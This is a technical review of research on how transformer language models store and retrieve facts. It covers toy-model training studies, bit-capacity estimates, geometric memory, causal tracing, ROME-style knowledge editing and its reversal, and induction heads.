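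Their explanation for this split is about which layer gets the clearer signal at the start. Training changes each weight along its gradient, which the model estimates from a batch of m examples. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of a single training step in a simplified one-layer model. They measured the decoding margin of the generic character, with N for the number of ordinary characters, α for the frequency of the generic one after the trigger, and learning rates left out:

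- feed-forward layer: margin of about α, with an error of order √(log N / m)
- attention: margin of about α/N, with an error that includes a term of order (log N)/m

The feed-forward signal stands out from the error once m is well above log N, while attention needs a number of examples roughly proportional to N. This is because the feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly at the last position, whereas untrained attention returns an average of the entire sequence, to which any one character contributes little. By the time attention could learn the generic character, the feed-forward layer already predicts it, so attention improves predictions more by finding the partner.

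This is a matter of speed, not of what the layers can store. When Chen and colleagues trained models without MLP layers, the attention value matrix also stored the generic association, in a separate and weak direction. That agrees with Nichani and colleagues' proof that either kind of layer can store the same facts.

The researchers then looked for the same split in Pythia-1B using LASER, which replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. After the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Truncating the MLP weights this way lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. They also tested 100 sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. At one point in training, truncation raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3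 to 12.3. As in the small model, Pythia learned to predict "the" first, from about the tenth training step, and began to favour the right name only after about 2,000 steps.

In Pythia, Chen and colleagues separated a tendency triggered by the word "in" from everything else the model does. Their experiment doesn't show that the model stores facts in attention and clichés in the MLP layers. They count factual recall as reasoning, because it combines a subject with a relation, and reserve "distributional association" for predictions that depend only on the last word. Truncation removes the weak directions of some MLP matrices, and the link between Madrid and Spain may well be in the strong ones. The removed directions also seem to have some use. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the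 prompt, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.0% to 53.8% with eight.

### Facts from invented biographies

Character pairs are a poor substitute for facts about people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. For each person, they held back some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't give the right birthplace in those tests by repeating a memorized sentence about that person.

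The researchers also calculated how well a model could do if it knew how common each birthplace is but nothing about any individual. The model reached this level very quickly in training, then stayed there for a long plateau before it began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The model's attention patterns change during the plateau even though its accuracy doesn't. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposing them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps than with patterns from an untrained model. At that early stage, the model attends to the words that reveal which attribute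 comes next and gives little attention to the name.

This gives a reason for the delay. An MLP layer can store a fact about James Frida Zhu at the position of his name, but the error that would teach it arises later, where the model predicts "Shanghai", and reaches the name only through attention. Until attention connects the two positions, the MLP layers get hardly any useful signal about individuals. Chen and colleagues found that the MLP layer learns before attention, and Zucchet and colleagues found the reverse. The two results are compatible because the model needs attention to learn a fact about someone named several words earlier, but not to learn an association with the last word.

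The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, though the model then took longer to learn about the rarer people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed mixture, especially with large populations. The attention patterns learned from a few people apparently also work for the rest.

Zucchet and colleagues also continued training the model on facts about a new set of people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its ability to recall facts about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns changed little. The researchers then trained a small MLP without attention on a simple recall task and saw the same collapse. They conclude that new facts corrupt old ones in the MLP layers. The evidence supports this, but stable attention patterns only show that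 the heads attend to the same positions. Any facts stored in the heads' value and output matrices could have changed without affecting the patterns.

### Two bits per parameter

The facts are random, so researchers can measure them in bits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), the source of the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues adapted, draws each attribute from a list of known length. A birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer take 7.6, 8.2, 6.6 and 8.0 bits respectively, and the pronoun takes 1 bit. The employer determines the city where the person works, so that city adds no bits. A biography therefore contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

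Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. GPT-2-style models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a biography takes up the equivalent of 24 parameters. A single neuron in the smallest GPT-2 has 1,536 weights, which counts against the idea that each neuron stores one fact.

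Models without MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. An attention-only transformer can evidently store facts roughly as efficiently as one with MLP layers, but this doesn't show how a model with both attention and MLP layers divides facts between them.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits each left the capacity unchanged, so the models were using at least a quarter of the space that 8-bit weights provide. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as a sign that the facts are stored very compactly across all layers. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

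### Cues that pull recall towards a wrong fact

In the experiments so far, an answer comes either from the weights or from the prompt. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that steer a model's recall of a stored fact in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* Asked to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", GPT-2 answers "Paris". If the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". Llama-2-7B makes the same mistake when the denial is repeated several times.

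They repeated this with a dataset of 21,919 facts, each paired with a false alternative. Putting "Do not think of Guam" before the question made the models more likely to rank Guam above the true answer, and repeating the sentence up to five times strengthened the effect. Most of the effect is copying, because the prompt contains the wrong answer. But words close in meaning to the wrong answer also worked. For example, "France" made a model more likely to answer "French", even though "French" wasn't in the prompt.

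Jiang and colleagues conclude that the words of a prompt act as clues to an associative memory, regardless of what the sentence means. In terms of the worked example, the extra words would move the query towards another fact's key, as in the disturbed query that returned v₃. Approximate copying might also explain the result. A head that copies "France" also raises the score of "French" if the two words have similar vocabulary vectors, and that requires no stored fact about the subject. The experiment can't distinguish a disturbed lookup from approximate copying, because both happen before the model produces a word.

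To isolate the idea that the tokens in a prompt act as clues to the answer, one experiment used a task in which every token stands for a list of yes-or-no properties. The informative tokens in a prompt share most of the answer's properties but are never the answer itself, and the remaining tokens are random. For "the capital of France", the clues would be "is a capital" and "is French", and the answer is whatever fits both. A one-layer transformer without an MLP layer solved the task by using attention to gather the clues and its value matrix to turn them into the answer. The prompt and the weights both contribute to every answer in this task, so it makes little sense to attribute an answer to only one of them.

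### Stored pairs or a stored rule

A model's weights can also store a rule for working out answers that the model never saw in training. In complexity control experiments, a model can fit the same training data either by memorizing answers or by learning such a rule. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses a task with 16 keys and eight symbols, where each symbol stands for a fixed reshuffling of the keys. Given a key and two symbols, the model has to apply both reshufflings in turn. The training data covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols. The model can memorize a table for each of these 45 pairs, or it can learn what each symbol does and combine them. Only the second solution works on the other 19 pairs.

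Ali found that the outcome depended on when he applied weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. The figures are accuracies on the unseen pairs:

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

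His explanation is that the table forms quickly and the rule slowly. Weight decay gradually weakens the table while the rule is still forming, and the model then relies on the rule instead.

The results are striking but need replication. Most come from three runs per setting on one task, and the effect didn't appear in modular arithmetic or on SCAN, a language-like benchmark. Ali's theory also doesn't fit his own numbers well. Under the theory, late weight decay should have no effect, and Ali reports none in the introduction, but the measured accuracy was 0.74. The theory can explain the failure of early weight decay only if the decay stops before the table has formed. Ali estimates that the table forms within the first 500 steps, but the early window ran for 5,000. Starting the window just 100 steps later raised the average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61. With the stated settings, 100 steps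 of weight decay shrink the weights by about 0.1%, which seems too little to explain that difference.

The uncontroversial part of the result is that, with the same data and architecture, some training runs end in a lookup table and others in a rule. A researcher who writes the training data therefore knows which predictions need information from the weights, but not whether the weights will store it as a table or a rule.

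### Facts stored as positions in a space

The facts in invented biographies are unrelated, since one person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's. Many real facts are linked. For example, Lyon is in France and France is in Europe, so Lyon is in Europe. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied what models do with linked facts. Their results are the most serious challenge to the view that models retrieve facts by lookup.

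The facts are the links of a large graph in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. Some training examples state that two nodes are neighbours, and together these cover every link. Others give the outermost node of a path and ask for the node on that path next to the centre. The model trains on these questions for 75% of the paths and is tested on the rest. The two ends of a test path never appear together in training.

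On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models answered with up to 100% accuracy. A lookup memory would have to step from neighbour to neighbour up to ten times in a single prediction. This is very hard to learn, because training gives no feedback on the intermediate steps, and a chain that is nearly right scores no better than a random one. When the researchers froze the embeddings, the vectors that represent the nodes, the models did fail.

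With trainable embeddings, the models had found a different way to store the links. Writing e for a node's embedding, the simplest forms of the two memories are

lookup: score of v given u = eᵤᵀ W eᵥ

geometric: score of v given u = eᵤ · eᵥ

The lookup memory stores links in the matrix W and uses the embeddings only as arbitrary labels, while the geometric memory stores links in the arrangement of the embeddings. In an invented example, the training data states only that A is next to B and B is next to C. A lookup memory with embeddings at right angles gives the pair A and C a score of 0. A geometric memory might place the three at angles of 0°, 40° and 80°. Both stated pairs then score 0.77 and the pair A and C scores 0.17, whereas a node from another path, at a right angle to A and C, would score 0 with either. The model has therefore represented a relation between A and C that no training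 example contained.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained models. The embeddings of a path's two ends were more similar to each other than to those of other paths. This was still true when they trained a model only on neighbours, so training on questions about paths can't have caused it.

They also tested other explanations for why the models learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. The models had enough capacity for a lookup table, since the same small architectures could fit the data that way when the embeddings were frozen. The geometry isn't easier to find either, since on small graphs gradient descent reached a lookup table in two steps and needed about 100 to reach the geometry. It also isn't much more compact, because a lookup table for sparse graphs like these is at most twice as complex.

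A stripped-down model with only embeddings and no layer in between was easier to explain. Its embeddings converge to the leading eigenvectors of the graph, the patterns that dominate after following links many times. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 2 and 1, ten steps along the links make the first 1,024 times stronger relative to the second. In this way, links between neighbours can produce information about distant nodes. It is still unknown why deeper models, which could use a lookup table instead, develop the same geometry.

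A geometric memory has no separate entry for each fact. In the example, moving C to 130°, at a right angle to B, would remove the link between B and C, but it would also change the score of A and C from 0.17 to −0.64, along with C's score for every other nearby node. In a lookup memory with embeddings at right angles, subtracting one outer product would remove the link without changing any others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric storage makes facts harder to edit or erase, though they didn't test this. They accept that the lookup view is sufficient for unrelated facts, and conjecture that real transformers use a mixture of the two. They don't know how to separate them in a network with many layers.

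The earlier experiments could not have found a geometric memory, because Bietti and colleagues froze their embeddings at random values, and so did Chen and colleagues in their small models. Freezing the embeddings made it possible to compare each matrix with an ideal lookup table, but it also prevented the models from storing anything in the arrangement of their embeddings.

### From small models to large ones

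The order of learning seems to carry over best. The character-task models, the biography models and Pythia-1B all learned general frequencies before specific answers, although their training data and sizes were very different.

Capacity measurements carry over less well to models trained on real text, which isn't a clean list of facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text useless, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances per fact. With a special token in front of the useful documents, it fell by only a factor of two. An estimate of a commercial model's capacity therefore depends on how often each fact appeared and what surrounded it, which outsiders rarely know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless uses factual capacity to estimate the size of closed models. It cites both Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter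 and a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 for GPT-style models. These figures differ by nearly a factor of two, even before accounting for the complications of real data.

Findings about where facts are stored carry over least well to large models. The small experiments found stored associations in MLP layers, attention value matrices and embeddings, depending on which parts the researchers had removed or frozen and whether the facts were linked. Large models have all of these parts, all trainable, and their training text contains both linked and unrelated facts. The geometric results are also hard to extend to large models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used only symbolic graphs and small to mid-sized models, and they note that pretrained models have had mixed success with two-step questions in ordinary language, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Such questions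 should be easy if the geometry were strong for facts of that kind. Researchers have to intervene in a pretrained model to find out where it stores a particular fact.

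## Interventions: tracing and editing facts in pretrained models

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. It works on any model whose weights are available, whatever the training data. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to trace facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They then edited the weights at the location this tracing identified. Much of the later work on where models store facts builds on or disputes these two experiments.

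### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, as they called their method, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses most of its information about what the prompt refers to, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run has the same noise, but at one position and layer the researchers overwrite the activation with the clean one. The rest of the computation then runs without further interference. The measure is the probability this recovers:

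indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. The largest average effects were as follows:

| Restored activation | Position | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
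| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

The model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. The effect at the last token of the subject was a new finding. Restoring one vector at that position recovered nearly half of the lost probability. However, the paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the same vector, which would make the gain about 6.5 percentage points.

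MLP layers account for most of the effect at the subject tokens. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The information therefore seems to build up over many layers. The position of the decisive token also varies between facts. It was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player.

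### The severing test

Restoring the residual stream at the subject could raise the probability of "Seattle" either because the restored vector already contains the answer or because later MLP layers use it to look the answer up. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector again but held the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run, so those layers couldn't respond to the restored vector. If the probability of "Seattle" still rises, the effect doesn't depend on those layers.

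When the MLP path was severed, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. The early vectors apparently matter because they supply the input to the middle MLP layers. By the higher layers, the result of the lookup seems to be in the residual stream already. Severing attention instead made no comparable difference.

The test is good evidence that the MLP layers are needed but poor evidence that early attention isn't. When researchers restore only the last token of a name, the other tokens of the name still contain noise. Attention at the last token collects information from those noisy positions whether or not researchers freeze its output, so freezing it can change little. An MLP layer, however, reads only its own position, which is clean again.

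Both experiments identify the activations through which the model retrieves "Seattle" on a given run, but neither establishes which weights store the fact. A layer could produce the same trace if it only recognised "Space Needle" as the name of one thing and a later layer looked up the fact.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They concluded that recall has three steps: early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to its vector, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract the answer.

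To study enrichment, they compared the residual stream at the subject's last token with the vocabulary vectors and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then counted how many of the 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. The mean of the subject's starting vectors gave an average share of only 4.1% in GPT-2. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at this position cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

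To trace the relation, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation before it takes in information about the subject.

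The evidence for extraction comes from the vectors that each attention block adds at the last position. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one of these vectors had the model's final answer as its highest-scoring token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, and the attention block moved it to first place, so attention does more than pass on the highest-scoring token. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since replacing the subject's vectors with ones from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

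The blocking experiments concern retrieval, and the vocabulary comparisons concern where an answer becomes readable. A further analysis examined storage by looking at the weights of the attention heads. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose value and output matrices place the answer among the top ten tokens when applied to a token of the subject. These associations were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2. The method is approximate because it applies the matrices to starting vectors, whereas the heads receive enriched vectors in a real run, but it suggests that heads store some of the facts they extract, as the theory allows.

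Later papers' differing summaries of this study are therefore compatible, since MLP layers and attention heads both help to supply the answer.

### ROME: writing one pair into the memory

Meng and colleagues had meanwhile tested fact storage directly with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as a linear memory. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME uses a key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model output "Paris".

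The key comes from running the model on the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the neuron activations at its last token. For the value, the researchers search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that position. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

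C is the sum of the outer products kkᵀ over other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The formula adds a single outer product to W, and the new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. If W was already the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, no other matrix that maps k\* to v\* fits those pairs better.

The worked example with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows what C does. Suppose an edit must change the output for the second key by a vector d. Adding the plain outer product of d and that key would also change the output for the third key by 0.8d. ROME changes it by only 0.59d, but it also changes the output for the first key by −0.35d, even though the first and second keys are orthogonal. The sum of the squared side effects falls from 0.64‖d‖² to 0.47‖d‖². It can't fall to zero because three keys in two dimensions can't be linearly independent.

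Meng and colleagues tested ROME on *CounterFact*, a dataset of false statements to insert, along with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one almost 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, which an edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also succeeded on the original prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. A method that changes individual "knowledge neurons" scored only 28.7% on the original prompts, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

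The edits also affected freely generated text. After ROME had changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. But the edits don't work in reverse, so the link from the Space Needle to Seattle and the link from Seattle's iconic landmark to the Space Needle need separate edits.

ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those MLP layers store the facts. But the search for v\* runs through all the later layers and can settle on any vector that makes the model answer "Paris", which could exist even at a layer that never stored the location of the Space Needle.

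### Does tracing predict where to edit?

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this separately for each fact, whereas the earlier comparison averaged over many facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured edit success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

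At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, but ROME could still change them.

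Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model answers when noise is added to the subject. In another test, the closest match to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise. They repeated these tests with fine-tuning and with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from training the model to answer correctly despite the noise, and even there choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the traces.

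The main test had little variation to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every layer except the last, where its failure presumably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But low variation can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held for success on rephrased prompts, for damage to similar facts, and for fine-tuning, where edit success varied more for other reasons.

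Another reply is that, as Meng and colleagues had conjectured, any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the layer that happens to store a fact needn't be a better place to edit than its neighbours. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. They find this puzzling, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, and ROME worked well even outside the middle layers.

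They favour the reply that tracing identifies where vectors contain a fact during a run, whereas editing identifies where changing the weights can alter the answer. On this view the traces remain valid, and they helped establish that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit. The inference from editing to storage is weakened more. A successful edit shows only that a layer can supply an answer, although changing weights had seemed to be the most direct test of storage, and the original fact could be elsewhere.

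### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts for each. The models included GPT models, Llama models from Meta, Qwen models from Alibaba, and smaller DeepSeek models built on Qwen or Llama.

Restoring clean activations at the last token of the subject gave the familiar result for most GPT and Llama models, with large effects in the early MLP layers. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers had large effects too. The researchers then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

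| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The two tests give conflicting results for attention in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Restoring attention's output raises the probability of the right answer considerably, but severing it has almost no effect. To resolve the conflict, the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in both model families. The researchers conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers, and that severing did not reveal this because information can take other routes through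 attention.

The noise that remains on the other subject tokens suggests another explanation for all three results, in which attention need not store any facts. If early attention in Qwen assembles a name from its tokens, restoring attention's clean output would bring back the complete name and have a large effect. Severing attention would have little effect, because the other tokens are noisy in that test anyway. Setting its output to zero would leave the MLP layers with an incomplete name to look up.

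The division between model families also has exceptions. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking early attention caused the clearer drop, although the other Llama models behaved like GPT. The results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent. The researchers say the causes of these differences remain unclear.

They recommend editing attention more than MLP layers in Qwen-based models. However, MLP edits already work in Qwen. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the edited model still preferred the original answer in only 1.7% of cases. As Hase and colleagues would expect, this success does not show where Qwen stores the facts.

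Current editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, still depend on the matrix C from ROME's formula. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the sampled keys don't use. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moir* that both methods protect only what appears in the text used to estimate C, usually Wikipedia. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 10.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. When the researchers estimated C from text that the model itself had generated, it solved 79.9%. The weights that these methods change to rewrite facts evidently also support arithmetic, so weights that are good for editing facts aren't necessarily used only for facts.

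### What an edit leaves behind

ROME's formula raises the question of whether an edit replaces the old fact or only hides it. For any query q, the edited matrix returns

Ŵq = Wq + Λ((C⁻¹k\*) · q)

The old matrix remains as the first term. The second term changes the output at the key k\* to v\*, but it is zero for any query whose dot product with C⁻¹k\* is zero. Swapping an entire MLP would instead remove the old matrix. A model edited with ROME might still return "Seattle" for an unusual query about the Space Needle, or because of another layer that the edit didn't touch.

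A rank-one change also leaves a recognisable trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this trace to identify which layer was edited. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to undo chosen edits without disturbing others. It works on the edited matrix's singular vectors, the perpendicular directions into which any matrix can be split. Reversal is stricter than unlearning because it must restore the original answer as well as remove the new one.

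Holmov and colleagues looked for something that all edits have in common. They trained a mask that sets some weights in an edited MLP matrix to zero and leaves the rest alone. The same mask had to work for many different edits, each of which had its own edited matrix. They rewarded it for making the original answer more probable than the inserted one, for removing few weights and for staying close to the original model's behaviour. On facts that the mask had never seen, the results were:

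| Model | Editing method | Weights removed | Original answer preferred | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The percentages of removed weights refer to a single edited layer. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't contain the original answers to facts outside its training set, and the model must still have been able to supply them. However, the test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

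Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact through attention: the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal at the subject, and later heads attend to it so much that it overrides the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of an answer was 0.045 for original facts before editing and 0.866 for the inserted ones after ROME. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They also use this account to explain why edits often fail to change related facts.

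The evidence for suppression is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. ROME chooses v\* to make the new answer as probable as possible, so the strong signal may come from how ROME constructs an edit and reveal little about how models store facts. The contrast was also much weaker in Llama-3.2, where the average probability rose eightfold but only to about 0.0002.

Edits can also be reversed without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) placed 16 trainable vectors in front of each prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 edited facts until the model favoured its original answers. They then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the model's top prediction matched its pre-edit prediction in 80% of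 cases. The figure was 49% when they used ordinary tokens, which anyone could type into a prompt, instead of trainable vectors.

The added vectors can't hold the answers to facts that weren't used to train them. Based on the formula for Ŵq, the old output may return because text before the subject changes the query that reaches the edited layer. If the new query has a smaller dot product with C⁻¹k\*, the update has less influence. The vectors might also shift the balance between the edited layer and other sources of the fact. Either way, the edit has changed what the model retrieves for ordinary queries but left much of what it stores in place. Even with a recovery rate of 80%, some edits may have destroyed the old association, since the facts that weren't recovered could be gone or the method could have failed to reach them.

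Baser and colleagues also tried the method on unedited models, and average factual recall improved by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. They read this as evidence that models store facts that ordinary prompts fail to retrieve. But training the vectors on factual prompts could also teach a model to name the answer directly instead of continuing the sentence some other way, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the gain.

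## Tests that separate recall from copying

Tracing and editing experiments use prompts that leave out the answer, so they show what a model does when it has to recall a fact. To learn whether copying relies on different parts of the model, researchers need prompts on which recall and copying give different answers, or a way to damage one ability and measure the other.

### The induction circuit

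An induction head continues the sequence A B … A with B, but it needs help from another head. The starting vector at B represents only B, so nothing at that position shows that A came before it. The full circuit has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it adds information about A, so the residual stream there represents "B, preceded by A".
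2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. This query matches keys that represent "preceded by A", so the head attends to B.
3. The head's value and output matrices turn the vector at B into a higher score for B as the next token.

The circuit works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, because only the procedure is in the weights. Researchers can therefore find induction heads with random tokens, where stored associations are useless. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, fed models sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated four times. In such a text, the token at position 57 also occurred at position 7, and the token to copy is at position 8. In general:

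prefix-matching score of a head = average attention from position t to position t − 49

A head with a score of 0.8 puts 80% of its attention on the token that it should copy. (The paper defines the score this way, but its description of the calculation mentions the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is one position before.)

Doan and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The model saw ten labelled examples and had to tell patterned strings such as XHXH from random ones such as ZEWF. Disabling one head made little difference. With three or more disabled, the share of patterned strings that the model recognised fell by between 75.4% and 76.7%. The model also began to produce broken output as more heads were disabled, so these heads do more than detect patterns.

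In-context matching, like the recall of stored facts, depends on both attention and MLP layers. The researchers identified MLP neurons that are more active when the model is repeating itself. Zeroing up to 250 of them in the last fifth of the layers lowered recognition by up to 60%.

### Induction in ordinary prose

Repeated random tokens are very unlike normal text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend to in passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention goes to "sinks", such as the marker at the start of the text, which a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. Only 1.7% of the rest goes to the classic induction target, the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

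Induction may still be important. The figure is an average over all positions, including many where there is nothing to copy, and a small amount of attention can decide a prediction. Oskin disabled no heads, so his figures can't show how much the model depends on any of them.

He also found that the heads respond to longer matches than the classic account describes. If a novel contains "the old man" and later "the old", the word "man" follows a two-token match, because both "the" and "old" are repeated. A token after a one-token match receives 1.71 times the head's average attention at the same distance. This rises to 3.80 times after a two-token match and about 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens.

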